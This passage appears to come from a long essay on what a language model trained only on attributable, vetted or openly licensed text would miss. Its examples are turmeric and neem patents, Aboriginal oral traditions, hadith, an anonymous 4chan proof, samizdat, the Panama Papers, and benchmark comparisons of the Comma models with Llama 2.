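The best-known dispute over such knowledge concerns turmeric, a spice that people in India have long put on cuts. On March 28, 1995, the US Patent and Trademark Office granted Suman Das and Hari Har Cohly, of the University of Mississippi Medical Center, a patent on healing wounds with turmeric powder. Rediff's *Why CSIR won the battle of Haldi* lists the patent's six claims. The first covered giving a patient turmeric to help a wound heal, and the rest covered particular ways of giving it and kinds of wound.

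An invention must be new to be patented, and the turmeric patent's own text acknowledged that turmeric was a traditional treatment for sprains and inflammation, according to Indian officials quoted in Down To Earth's *That's an old remedy* (1996). Under American law at the time, an invention's prior knowledge or use in the United States could defeat a patent, but knowledge or use abroad counted only if somebody had patented the invention or described it in a printed publication. Millions of Indians' everyday use of turmeric therefore didn't count by itself.

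In October 1996, the Council of Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), an Indian government body, asked the patent office to re-examine the patent. CSIR needed a document and, according to Down To Earth's *Knowledge without power* (1997), relied on a paper that three scientists published in the *Journal of the Indian Medical Association* in 1953. The patent office rejected all six claims on August 13, 1997.

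Down To Earth says that older texts of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine, also mentioned the remedy but could not satisfy the American rule. The claim about the rule is probably too strong, because a printed edition of an old text is a publication, and India has relied on such editions in later cases.

Indian farmers who used neem tree extract as a pesticide were in a worse position because they had passed the method on by word of mouth. Suman Sahai, who led an Indian campaign group, told the magazine that a petition on their behalf stood no chance in the United States. European patent law, by contrast, recognizes earlier use and spoken disclosure anywhere in the world. In 2000 the European Patent Office revoked a patent on a neem fungicide after an Indian businessman testified about earlier use. Congress has since removed the geographical limit from American law for applications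 filed from March 2013.

A developer who strictly limited which sources could be used for training would be in much the same position as the American patent office in 1997. The model would learn about the use of turmeric on wounds from the 1953 paper, but not about any practice that no acceptable source had described.

### A library built for patent examiners

India responded to the turmeric case by making more of its traditional medicine easy to cite. Down To Earth's *Patenting a tradition* (1997) reports that by November 1997 the government was planning an institute to catalogue the medicinal uses of plants in old Indian literature. CSIR later built the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library, whose staff extract remedies from classical books and describe them in five languages that patent examiners use. The library held 203,200 formulations by about 2009, according to a presentation published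 by WIPO.

V. K. Gupta, then the Library's director, explained in *Indian TKDL as a Model to Prevent Misappropriation* (2011) that material printed anywhere, in any language, can show that an invention is old, but only if an examiner can find it. The Library's staff also look for suspicious applications. In 2015 they opposed a British company's European patent application for a hair-loss treatment made from turmeric, pine bark and green tea, and BioSpectrum's *India foils UK company's bid to patent use of turmeric* (2015) credits them with stopping it.

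Some of the books they cite would fail an author rule. The first exhibit in TKDL's *Pre-Grant Opposition under Section 25.(1) of Indian Patent Act 1970*, an objection to another turmeric application, is credited to Ravana, the demon king of the *Ramayana* epic. This doesn't matter to a patent examiner, who needs to know what the book contains and when it became public. A developer who required a real, identifiable author would have to reject the book or accept its modern publisher instead. The Library also can't help with knowledge that was never recorded in a book, such as the farmers' use of neem.

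Neither the turmeric ruling nor the Library establishes that a remedy works. Chinese research on malaria gives a better idea of how often old remedies do. In the early 1970s Tu Youyou's team tested more than 380 extracts from about 200 herbs on infected mice. Nearly all the extracts proved to be of no use, but one of the herbs, sweet wormwood, yielded artemisinin, which became the basis of the standard treatment for malaria. Tu found a clue to extracting it in a fourth-century handbook by Ge Hong, a named author who had collected other people's remedies.

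Some traditional medicines are also dangerous. In 2008 American researchers reported that about a fifth of the Ayurvedic products they bought online contained lead, mercury or arsenic. A developer who removed all unsigned folk medicine would exclude a lot of bad advice along with a few valuable clues.

### Stories about a rising sea

In an oral tradition, the tellers may know whose story it is. Nunn and Reid (2016), in *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast*, gathered stories from 21 places around Australia about land that the sea now covers. People had written these stories down since European settlement began in 1788. Nunn and Reid thank the original Aboriginal owners but say that their identities are "largely lost", although the names of the colonists who wrote the stories down survive in the bibliography.

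Nunn and Reid used sea charts to work out how much lower the sea must have been for each story to be true. They then compared that depth with a reconstruction of past sea levels to find when the sea was last that low. In a story from the south coast, an ancestral figure called Ngurunduri chases his two wives as they flee along a strip of land towards Kangaroo Island, and makes the sea rise and drown them. People could have crossed on foot only when the sea was at least 32 metres lower, which was about 10,000 years ago.

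Two of the 21 groups of stories might be recent. Nunn and Reid estimate that most of the others are between about 7,000 and 13,000 years old, far beyond the 500 to 800 years that scholars usually think memories of particular events can last.

The method gives the age of a story only if the story records something people saw. The sea around Australia has been close to its present level for about 7,000 years, so it would also assign a great age to an invented tale about walking to an island. Nunn and Reid recognise this problem and mention Aboriginal stories that connect falling meteors with craters formed long before anyone lived in Australia. They think people are less likely to have invented stories about drowned land, but this is debatable, since an island just off the coast might easily prompt a story about how it was cut off.

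Nunn and Reid's main argument that the stories recall the ancient rise in sea level is that people all around the coast told similar ones, each fitted to the local geography. They know of none in which the sea fell. The historian David Henige gave the sceptical case in the title of an earlier article, *Impossible to Disprove Yet Impossible to Believe* (2009). Nunn and Reid concede that nobody can ever prove the connection.

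Nunn and Reid suggest how a story might survive for so long. In some Aboriginal communities today, a man teaches his children the stories of his land, and his sister's children must judge whether his son has learned them properly. They caution that this doesn't show that people did the same thousands of years ago.

Hamacher, Nunn and colleagues (2023), in *The Archaeology of Orality*, studied traditions of the Palawa, the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, and found a clue to the traditions' age that doesn't depend on sea charts. The elders said that when the sea made Tasmania an island, a bright star was near the south celestial pole, the point around which the southern sky appears to turn. No bright star is there now, but the Earth's axis slowly changes direction, and the University of Melbourne's *Tasmanian Aboriginal oral traditions among the oldest recorded narratives* reports that the description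 fits the sky of more than 10,000 years ago. A storyteller could hardly have worked that out from the modern sky, though the argument depends on the researchers having identified the right star from colonial records.

Geologists had already established that the sea rose, so a model could learn that without the stories. The stories may add what people saw and what they called the places they lost. The Indindji people of Queensland still tell of Mudaga, an island named after its pencil pines, although the sea covered it thousands of years ago. Even a model trained under a strict attribution rule could learn this story, because Nunn and Reid repeat it in a signed, peer-reviewed article. It would miss the stories that no scholar has published, and Nunn and Reid say there are signs of more. Wikipedia has a similar gap because its editors generally require published sources.

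Many spoken traditions are missing from ordinary corpora too, so relaxing a rule about authors would not recover them. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) compared the strength of 7,613 languages in daily life with the amount of material each has online. They classify 27% as strong in daily life but nearly absent online. They describe these as languages with millions of speakers, which overstates the case, because a language only needs to score above the median for strength in daily life. Still, Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has much less of a presence online than Icelandic, with about 320,000.

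### Hadith and named chains of speakers

People can also pass on knowledge by word of mouth and keep track of who it came from. A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did. It normally comes with an *isnad*, a list of the people who passed it on, going back to someone who knew him.

Muslim scholars of the eighth and ninth centuries tested these chains rigorously. They collected biographical information on thousands of transmitters and checked whether each person could have met the next one in the chain, had a reputation for honesty, and remembered or copied reports accurately. They also compared different versions of a report to find mistakes. They gave the highest grade, *sahih* or "sound", only to reports with an unbroken chain of reliable people, no hidden defect, and no conflict with stronger reports.

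Muhammad al-Bukhari, who compiled the most respected Sunni hadith collection, kept about 7,000 reports, or roughly 2,600 without repetitions. According to tradition, he chose them from 600,000, but that number counts a saying once for each chain of people who passed it on.

A missing or unidentified transmitter usually lowered a report's grade. Sunni scholars generally made an exception for an unnamed Companion (someone who had met Muhammad) because they considered all the Companions trustworthy. Many scholars would still use a report graded weak to encourage good conduct, but not to decide a point of law.

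Even this test could not rule out invented chains. In *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950), the historian Joseph Schacht argued that people in legal disputes had often extended chains backwards to give later opinions the Prophet's authority. On this view, an unusually complete chain may be suspicious. Harald Motzki, a later historian, compared the reports' chains with their wording and traced some reports to the first century of Islam, earlier than Schacht had thought likely. Historians still disagree about how much of the material is authentic.

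Hadith scholars spent generations investigating a few thousand people. A developer who trained a model only on attributable sources would have to establish who wrote many millions of pages, and people who wanted to influence the model would have a reason to invent authors.

### A proof from an anime forum

Anonymous writing online sometimes contains results that experts don't have. In September 2011 a user of 4chan, a message board where most people post without names, asked how many episodes someone would have to watch to see the 14 first-season episodes of the anime series *The Melancholy of Haruhi Suzumiya* in every possible order. Fans disagreed about which order was best.

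Three episodes can be watched in six orders, and the list 123121321 contains all six in nine viewings because the orders overlap. Mathematicians call such a list a superpermutation, and they have no general formula for the shortest one.

Less than an hour later, another anonymous user posted a proof that a list for *n* episodes must have at least n! + (n − 1)! + (n − 2)! + n − 3 viewings. Here n!, read "n factorial", is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, which is also the number of possible orders. For three episodes the formula gives 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9, so the list above is the shortest possible. For 14 episodes it gives 93,884,313,611.

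The proof counts the unavoidable viewings. After the first complete order, each new order takes at least one more viewing. A single viewing can only move the first episode of the current order to the end, which turns 123 into 231, then 312, then back to 123. Reaching an order outside this cycle takes at least two viewings. There are (n − 1)! such cycles, which accounts for the second term. The anonymous user then grouped the cycles into larger loops and showed that the viewer needs roughly another (n − 2)! viewings to visit enough of them.

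Only one professional mathematician, Nathaniel Johnston, seems to have noticed the proof at the time, and he didn't check it carefully, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mystery Math Whiz and Novelist Advance Permutation Problem* (2018). He mentioned the result in a blog post, *"Obvious" Does Not Imply "True"*, and linked to what he called a "not-so-pretty proof sketch".

Seven years later, mathematicians working on the problem could still miss the proof. In October 2018, Vatter (2018) told a mailing list about a new paper he had written with Michael Engen. In it, they stated that nobody had ever improved an older, weaker lower bound. Another mathematician, Robin Houston, pointed out that somebody had, but that the proof was "hard to cite" because it appeared on a wiki under the name "Anonymous".

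Houston and Jay Pantone each checked the proof and found that it worked. They wrote it up with Vatter in *A lower bound on the length of the shortest superpattern* (2018), whose first author is "Anonymous 4chan Poster". Other mathematicians soon cited the result in papers such as *Superpermutation Matrices* (2019).

A model trained in early October 2018 on only signed mathematical papers would not have seen the proof. It could have learned the result from Johnston's blog if the developer had also accepted signed blogs. Today it could also learn the proof from the write-up, unless the developer required every author's real name.

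The anonymous user's result still limits how short a superpermutation anyone can find. In July 2026 Uku Raudvere and William Echols posted shorter superpermutations for 8, 9 and 10 symbols than the best general method produces, and Echols used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find his, according to Epoch AI's *Short Superpermutations over 8, 9, and 10*. For eight symbols, the general method produces a superpermutation 46,205 symbols long. Scientific American's *How Anime Fans Stumbled upon a Mathematical Proof* gives the anonymous user's minimum as 46,085, so no one can shorten it by more than 120 symbols.

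### Claims that anyone can check

Readers could check the proof without knowing who wrote it, but doing so required time and skill. Pantone told Quanta Magazine that checking it "took a lot of work" because the user had not explained the main ideas clearly.

A proposed superpermutation is much easier to check, since a program can search it for every possible order. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the problem, the model found the lists by Raudvere and Echols online and submitted them. The lists passed because they were correct, although the program could not identify who had discovered them.

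The statistician William Sealy Gosset published as "Student" because his employer, the Guinness brewery in Dublin, did not let its staff publish under their own names. In 1908 he described a way to judge how far an average from a few measurements might be wrong. It became the basis of the t-test, one of the most widely used tests in science.

Gosset had partly guessed his formula. He tested it by drawing 750 small samples from the body measurements of 3,000 criminals, and Ronald Fisher later supplied a full proof. In 1908 a reader could not have checked that Student was Gosset, although the journal's editor knew. Today the paper would pass a rule requiring an identifiable author, so a developer applying that rule would have to update its records when writers become identifiable.

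The pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto published the paper describing Bitcoin, a digital currency, in 2008 and released the software in early 2009. Programmers could read the code and run it without trusting Nakamoto. Mathematicians later found that the paper underestimated an attacker's chance of spending the same coins twice, and they could correct the error using only the published argument. Checking the code and the mathematics could not have shown whether people would treat bitcoins as money.

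Much practical advice can be tested by trying it, though the result is not always clear. Someone who follows an unsigned tip for freeing a stuck bolt will soon know whether it worked on that bolt. A cold remedy is harder to judge because most people recover anyway.

Readers can't repeat someone else's experience, whether the writer is a patient describing a side effect or a witness hiding from danger. They have to rely on what they know about the writer or compare many similar accounts. Drug safety researchers have tried comparing accounts on a large scale. Clinical trials often miss rare side effects, since a trial would need about 10,000 people to detect one that affects fewer than 1 in 10,000, according to *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals*. Millions of patients post about their medicines online, many under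 pseudonyms.

Results on the largest platforms have been disappointing. In *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) ran standard statistical methods on Twitter and Facebook posts about a wide range of drugs for WEB-RADR, a European research project. They concluded that the approach "performs poorly" and that regulators should not use it at the expense of other monitoring.

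*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Golder, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 60 studies that compared social media with another source. Most favoured social media as a supplement. Patients' posts often showed patterns similar to those in official reports, though they tended to mention side effects less often. Nine studies found that the posts revealed problems earlier, and seven of those used health forums or sites where patients review drugs. People on a forum for one disease may describe their treatment in more detail than they would on Twitter, which could explain part of the disagreement between studies.

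Golder and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, so the number of favourable results is limited evidence. Many such studies also start from side effects that regulators already know about, and an early warning is easier to find when the researcher knows what to look for. The evidence suggests that a model trained without pseudonymous posts would lose some early reports and patients' descriptions of what a side effect is like, but relatively little about well-established risks.

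### Knowledge that communities want to keep

Some communities would not regard their absence from a corpus as a loss. Nunn and Reid note that Aboriginal storytellers care about who has the authority to tell a story as well as whether it is told correctly. A developer who copies a story from a website ignores that authority, even if the story is accurate and the site is public.

A rule that requires a named author gives these communities little protection, because outsiders have often published the communities' knowledge under their own names. For example, Nunn and Reid's collection includes a Kurnai story about a ceremonial instrument that only men were supposed to handle. The story comes from an 1880 book by two colonial writers, Lorimer Fison and A. W. Howitt. The book has named authors and its copyright has expired, so it would pass the first three levels without anybody consulting the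 Kurnai.

An established publisher may not protect a community's secrets either. In 1976 Pitjantjatjara men went to court in Australia's Northern Territory over *Nomads of the Australian Desert*, a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. It revealed religious secrets that their community had shared with him in confidence decades earlier. The court stopped its sale in the territory. Until then, the book would have qualified as a reliable source under almost any provenance rule.

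Licences protect communities better when the communities own the rights. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of recordings from volunteers and used them to build its own speech recognition tools. It refuses to give the recordings to large technology companies, and its licence requires that any project using them benefit Māori. Those conditions keep the recordings out of openly licensed corpora, though a developer could still negotiate a private agreement.

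Khanna and Li favour letting communities govern their own datasets and receive a share of the money made from models that use them. Each community could then decide which stories to contribute and on what terms, which a general ban on unsigned text wouldn't allow.

India's government has faced the same choice over its Library. It has to show a remedy to patent examiners to stop a foreign company from patenting it, but publishing the Library in full would let any company use the remedies without paying. For years the government let only patent offices search the Library, under agreements that barred them from passing on its contents. In 2022 it approved wider access for paying users.

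## What would be lost of testimony whose authors hide from danger?

The 4chan user who solved the anime problem could have safely signed the proof. But a prisoner who describes a beating by guards, or a clerk who copies a company's false accounts, may stay anonymous to avoid punishment.

A model trained only on attributable sources would tend to learn least about abuses of power in the places where they are worst. Where a government imprisons its critics, requiring a named author would exclude much of what they write, but the government's own statements would still be included because officials can sign them safely. The requirement would exclude little of the work of critics who can safely sign their names.

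### A bulletin typed in Moscow

On April 30, 1968, a typed bulletin that became known as the *Chronicle of Current Events* began to circulate in Moscow. It was samizdat, the Russian word for writing that people copied and passed on privately to get around the censor. Its first page carried the article on free expression from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to openDemocracy's *Talented solidarity*. Over the next 15 years its editors reported on arrests, labour camps and hundreds of political trials.

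No issue of *A Chronicle of Current Events* gave an editor's name or a postal address, according to *The "Chronicle" in Russian*, on the website that now hosts the bulletin. The editors and their assistants typed a top copy and five carbon copies at a time, then gave each one to somebody they trusted, who typed six more. Three rounds of typing would produce 216 copies.

The fifth issue of the *Chronicle* told readers to give their news to whoever had handed them their copy, who would pass it to the person who had supplied them. It also warned readers not to trace the chain themselves, because people would take them for police informers. Hadith scholars wanted to know every person in a chain, but the *Chronicle* was safe only if each person knew just the next one. Its editors often couldn't have named the original source of a report even if they had wanted to.

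The bulletin's editors had other ways to keep it accurate. They told readers when they could not confirm a report and printed corrections in later issues. The reports also gave defendants' names, charges and trial dates, which other people could check. The *New York Times* praised the bulletin's "utter lack of melodrama".

In December 1969 the KGB, the Soviet security police, arrested the *Chronicle*'s first editor, the poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya, and a court sent her to a psychiatric hospital. The *Chronicle* stopped appearing late in 1972 because the KGB had threatened arrests whenever a new issue came out. It returned in May 1974, when Tatyana Velikanova, a mathematician, and two colleagues told a press conference that they would distribute it openly. A court later sentenced Velikanova to four years in a labour camp and five years of internal exile. A developer applying the author level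 at the time would have needed the same information the KGB was seeking.

The *Chronicle* entered the public record in English through people who could safely put their names to it. Peter Reddaway, a British scholar, translated the first 11 issues in *Uncensored Russia* (1972) and dedicated the book to the editors, "whose identities are unknown to me". Amnesty International, the London-based human rights organisation, began publishing translations of later issues in April 1971, according to A Chronicle of Current Events' *The "Chronicle" in English*. Radio Liberty, an American-funded station that broadcast to the Soviet Union, was another route. It set up a special unit in Munich in 1968, according to Corti (2018) in *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat*.

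Amnesty's edition would pass the author level if a developer accepted the organisation that translated and published a text in place of its author. It is less clear whether the edition would pass the vetting level, because Amnesty's staff could not visit a Soviet camp to check what a prisoner had reported. They could judge how reliable the *Chronicle* had been in the past, but a strict developer might want somebody to have checked each report.

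### The Panama Papers

In early 2015 somebody using the name "John Doe" offered the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* internal files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. Press Gazette's *Panama Papers* reports that the source never met the journalists and communicated only through encrypted messages. One of the newspaper's two chief editors told Reuters, in a report carried by Malaysiakini, that he did not know how the source had got the files. A founder of the law firm said hackers had stolen them.

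The journalists could test the 11.5 million files without knowing who John Doe was, because a forger would have had to make them all agree with outside evidence. They compared the files with public registers, witness testimony and court rulings, as the paper's reporter Bastian Obermayer explained in Inquirer's *News group claims huge trove of data on offshore accounts*. They also checked them against a smaller, independent set of the firm's documents that German tax authorities had bought earlier, according to OCCRP's *Under Scrutiny*.

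The newspaper shared the files with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), an American organisation that coordinates reporters in different countries. About 400 journalists spent a year on the files before the first stories appeared in April 2016. By the end of that year, governments and companies in 79 countries had opened 150 inquiries, audits or investigations, according to ICIJ's *New Panama Papers leak reveals Mossack Fonseca's chaotic scramble*. Iceland's prime minister resigned. ICIJ estimates in *Ten years after the Panama Papers* that governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion because of the investigation.

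In April 2026 a court in Cologne convicted Christoph Zollinger, a former co-owner of the law firm, of aiding and abetting tax evasion. The indictment listed 50 offshore companies, and Zollinger admitted the charge, as ICIJ's *Former co-owner of Panama Papers law firm convicted* reports. The public now has a court's finding about conduct that John Doe, whose identity is still secret, helped to expose.

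In June 2024 a judge in Panama applied a strict provenance rule to the firm's records and acquitted all 28 defendants in the Panama Papers case. Prosecutors had submitted electronic records on paper, without a proper account of who had handled them. They also hadn't supplied hash values, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. JURIST's *Panama court acquits all defendants in "Panama Papers" and "Car wash" cases* (2024) reports that the judge rejected these records and found the remaining evidence too weak. The prosecutors appealed.

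The anonymous source doesn't seem to have been the main problem. A Panamanian lawyer quoted in ICIJ's *Panama's new president labels Panama Papers a 'hoax' as experts voice concerns* (2024) says the authorities had obtained many of the records themselves when they inspected the firm's offices. The judge's decision meant that prosecutors had not shown the files to be unaltered. That is a good reason not to convict somebody, but much weaker evidence that the files are false. Panama's new president nevertheless called the Panama Papers "an international hoax" when he welcomed the acquittals in his inauguration speech.

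### What disappears on the way into print

Much hidden testimony becomes public through an attributed report by someone who can safely sign it. The report comes later than the original and contains less.

The delay can be long. According to *CCE in English*, from A Chronicle of Current Events, Reddaway also translated issues 12 to 15 of the *Chronicle*, all from 1970, but nobody published those translations until 2015. The Panama Papers took more than a year to reach the public, even with hundreds of people working on them.

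Detail would also be lost, because most of the emails and contracts in the 11.5 million files remain private. ICIJ and its partners published hundreds of stories from the files, and ICIJ later released a searchable database of more than 200,000 companies. Some of this loss is desirable, because training on the raw files would expose people who appear in them but had done nothing wrong. In ICIJ's *How Panama Papers, the story too big for one news outlet*, the journalists say they wanted to protect these people.

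Editors also prefer to cover large cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Journalists exposed 13% of the cases that did not come out through the company's own management. Weighting each case by the fines and settlements that followed raises their share to 24%. A clerk who reports a small theft at a small firm is unlikely to interest a national newspaper.

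Whether testimony gets out also depends on where the witness lives. The Panama Papers named people from more than 200 countries and territories, according to Primicias' *Todos los acusados en el caso de los 'Papeles de Panamá'*, but the journalists who studied them came from 80. Those journalists could still investigate the other countries from abroad, but a witness in a country without a free press needs a safe way to reach somebody outside it. Even the *Chronicle*, which had contacts among foreign correspondents in Moscow, began mainly with news from Moscow and Leningrad. The *Chronicle* needed years to build the network that sent it regular reports from places such as Ukraine, Lithuania and Armenia, as A Chronicle of Current Events' *About* (2026) describes.

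Many whistleblowers give their names, so a rule requiring named authors would exclude only part of what they disclose. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's research on its own harms in 2021. Both were unnamed when newspapers first published their documents, and both came forward within three weeks.

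Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government misconduct. But he had a public trial, and newspapers could report it. People in more repressive countries have less reason to expect either, so famous named whistleblowers are a poor guide to how often people put their names to testimony.

### How often anonymous informants expose fraud

Fraud investigators have better figures on this than human rights researchers do. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from around the world. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audits did. More than half of the tips came from employees, and 14% were anonymous.

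Multiplying the two shares suggests that anonymous tips uncovered about 6% of the frauds. The figure is rough because ACFE's members chose which cases to report, and because the categories of informant add up to more than 100%, so some tips must fall into more than one. The survey also covers only discovered frauds, so it can't measure how many anonymous tips were false or how many frauds went unreported out of fear.

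Most of these tips would never reach a training corpus anyway. An employee typically sends one to a manager or through a company's reporting system, and nobody publishes it. The survey is evidence that anonymous people often know something important, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge an admissibility rule would remove from a model.

Dyck and colleagues looked at larger frauds that became public. Of the cases exposed by someone outside management, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator that polices such frauds, 7%. Employees did well because they came across evidence in their ordinary work, whereas an outsider had to search for it.

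In 37% of the 27 cases where an employee exposed a fraud, the employee hid their identity. (The paper's introduction gives 45%, but 37% fits its other numbers better.) Among those who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them into leaving or significantly changed their job. Of the journalists who exposed a fraud, 75% put their names to the story, and they tended to have better careers afterwards than colleagues in similar jobs. A journalist can therefore benefit from signing a report even when the source would suffer for being named.

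The numbers are small, and the cases are more than 20 years old. American law now offers more protection. Since 2011, for instance, whistleblowers with a lawyer have been able to report anonymously to the Securities and Exchange Commission and still claim a reward. The study may also undercount employees, because Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that some had secretly tipped off the journalists and others who received the credit.

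### Forged, selective and planted leaks

A developer has good reason to be suspicious of raw leaks, because anyone who wants to plant false text in a corpus can call it a leak, and leaving out the name then looks like a sensible precaution. Journalists who authenticate documents before reporting on them should catch many forgeries.

News outlets don't catch every error before publishing. In September 2004 the American broadcaster CBS News presented memos that appeared to show that President George W. Bush had received special treatment in the National Guard in the 1970s. Within hours "Buckhead", a pseudonymous user of a conservative web forum, argued that the typeface came from a modern computer. CBS admitted 12 days later that it could not prove the memos were genuine. A developer who collected text that week and accepted only vetted sources would have included a licensed transcript of the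 broadcast but excluded Buckhead's post. Newspapers soon covered the doubts under their reporters' names, so a model trained later could have learned about the mistake.

Forgers can also put false statements into genuine documents. In 2016 hackers stole files from David Satter, an American journalist who writes about Russia. A pro-Russian group published one with changes that made Satter appear to be coordinating critical articles by a wide range of Russian journalists and activists. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed the changes by comparing the published version with the original. A developer with only the altered file could not have made that comparison.

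Authenticating leaked documents does less to correct for how they were selected. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the US Democratic Party, and WikiLeaks published them just before the party's convention. The emails were largely genuine, but readers saw only one party's private correspondence. The Panama Papers are also selective, though perhaps not by design, because they come from a single law firm. They therefore can't show which countries' citizens hide the most money offshore.

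Editors have the most trouble when an unnamed source offers no documents. In September 2002 the *New York Times* reported claims by unnamed American officials that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for its nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television the same day. After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators concluded that the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets, and in 2004 the newspaper acknowledged that some of its reporting had not been rigorous enough. Unlike the *Chronicle*'s editors, who had needed anonymity to stay out of prison, these officials used it to make a case for war without having to answer for their claims.

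A developer who relies on established editors will exclude most crude forgeries but admit some claims that powerful people have planted. The Panama Papers deserve more trust than the story about the tubes because the journalists could compare their files with outside records. Both would pass vetting if the developer asked only whether a reputable newspaper had published them.

### If the rule excluded attributed reports

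Requiring a named source for every statement in an article would keep out the unnamed officials' claims about the tubes, but also most of what the newspapers reported about Mossack Fonseca's files. The founder's complaint about hackers and the president's speech would remain because each has a named speaker. A model could then learn that a head of state had called the Panama Papers a hoax without learning what was in them.

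The same would happen with the Soviet Union. A rule that allowed only attributable sources would admit the court's verdict against Velikanova for anti-Soviet agitation but exclude the bulletins she had helped to produce. The developer might have adopted the rule for the sake of honesty, but the model would learn the government's side of the case and very little of hers.

Official findings would fill some of these gaps. But the judgment in Cologne came ten years after the newspapers' stories, and German prosecutors might never have brought the case without the leak. Most people who appear in leaked files never face a court, so no official finding will cover them.

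A rule that excluded attributed reports of anonymous testimony seems hard to tolerate. Admitting them means accepting that Amnesty or a newspaper can take responsibility for what an unnamed person said, as readers of the Associated Press already do. The developer would also have to accept some planted claims. The model would still miss testimony that no editor published, which is most likely to come from countries where the state controls the press.

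Some missing names eventually become public, as Gosset's did, and historians now know who edited the *Chronicle*. "Caesar", a Syrian military police photographer, smuggled tens of thousands of pictures out of the country in 2013, many of people who had died in detention. He revealed his name, Farid al-Madhhan, in February 2025, two months after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. A developer waiting for that name would have left Caesar's own account out of every model for more than 11 years, while the government was still running the prisons.

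## How able is a model trained only on openly licensed text?

In a legal filing quoted in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), OpenAI argued that nobody could build the leading models of the day without copyrighted text. Openly licensed text is still copyrighted, so the more useful question is how good a model can get when every owner has given permission. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by training several models on the Common Pile. The largest roughly matched models from 2023 and early 2024 trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. They did well on exam questions and coding, but clearly worse on some questions about everyday activities.

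### Identical models, different text

Kandpal and colleagues first trained models of identical design on several corpora, so any difference in the scores should come mainly from the text. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. Their openly licensed corpus was the Comma dataset, a filtered and reweighted version of the Common Pile. The strongest competitor was FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages.

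| Benchmark | What each question asks | Score from guessing | Comma dataset | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | The answer to an exam question in one of 57 subjects, such as law or physics | 25 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| ARC | The answer to a science question from a school test | About 25 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| HellaSwag | Which ending makes sense for a description of an everyday activity | 25 | 39.9 | 48.2 |
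| PIQA | Which of two methods would achieve a practical goal | 50 | 65.8 | 73.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | How ordinary things relate, such as where people keep them | 20 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

The Comma model had the highest MMLU score of any in the comparison and tied with FineWeb on ARC. Its MMLU lead means little, because it is only 0.4 points and both models scored barely above chance. Comma trailed FineWeb by much more on the other three benchmarks. Across all seven benchmarks the team used, Comma averaged 40.8 and FineWeb 43.7.

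Comma did better than every other openly licensed corpus in the test. Common Corpus averaged 37.6, and the Open License Corpus, built for a model called SILO, averaged 37.3. KL3M came last with 36.2. It is the closest of these corpora to the vetting level, since it consists almost entirely of government documents and company filings. Its model scored 29.9 on HellaSwag and 26.3 on MMLU, so it had learned almost nothing that either benchmark measures. A broader collection of vetted text, with modern journalism and textbooks, would probably do better.

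Comma's HellaSwag score came partly from about 3 gigabytes of openly licensed question sets and similar tasks in the dataset. When the team left them out, the score fell from 39.9 to 37.6. The PIQA score dropped two points, and the other scores hardly changed.

### Comma and Llama 2

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma 1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma 2T on 2 trillion. They compared each with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same number of tokens.

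Among six models, Comma 1T scored highest on five of 11 benchmarks and had the highest average, 54.7, by a small margin. Its HellaSwag score of 62.6 was the lowest of the six, and the next lowest was 70.3.

The table compares Comma 2T with Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, and with Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 18 times as many tokens as Comma 2T. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short computer programs, and the scores in the table allow ten attempts at each program.

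| Benchmark | Comma 2T | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 62.8 | 66.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (the harder ARC questions) | 45.8 | 48.5 | 57.2 |
| PIQA | 72.5 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| HellaSwag | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 57.4 | 55.8 | 71.3 |

Comma 2T has a higher average than Llama 2 only because of the two coding benchmarks. Without them, Llama 2 leads by 62.1 to 60.6. DeepSeek LLM, which had the same training budget, averaged 58.8 across all the benchmarks, higher than either model.

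Training choices alone can move some of these scores by several points. Kandpal and colleagues repeated the 1-trillion-token run twice with larger batches (the text processed before each parameter update). In one repeat, they also changed the order of the text, so that the first third of training was mostly patents. ARC-Challenge scores ranged from 45.2 to 50.8 across the three runs, so Comma 2T's small deficit there may mean nothing. HellaSwag scores ranged only from 60.8 to 62.9, so the 12-point gap with Llama 2 is hard to attribute to such choices.

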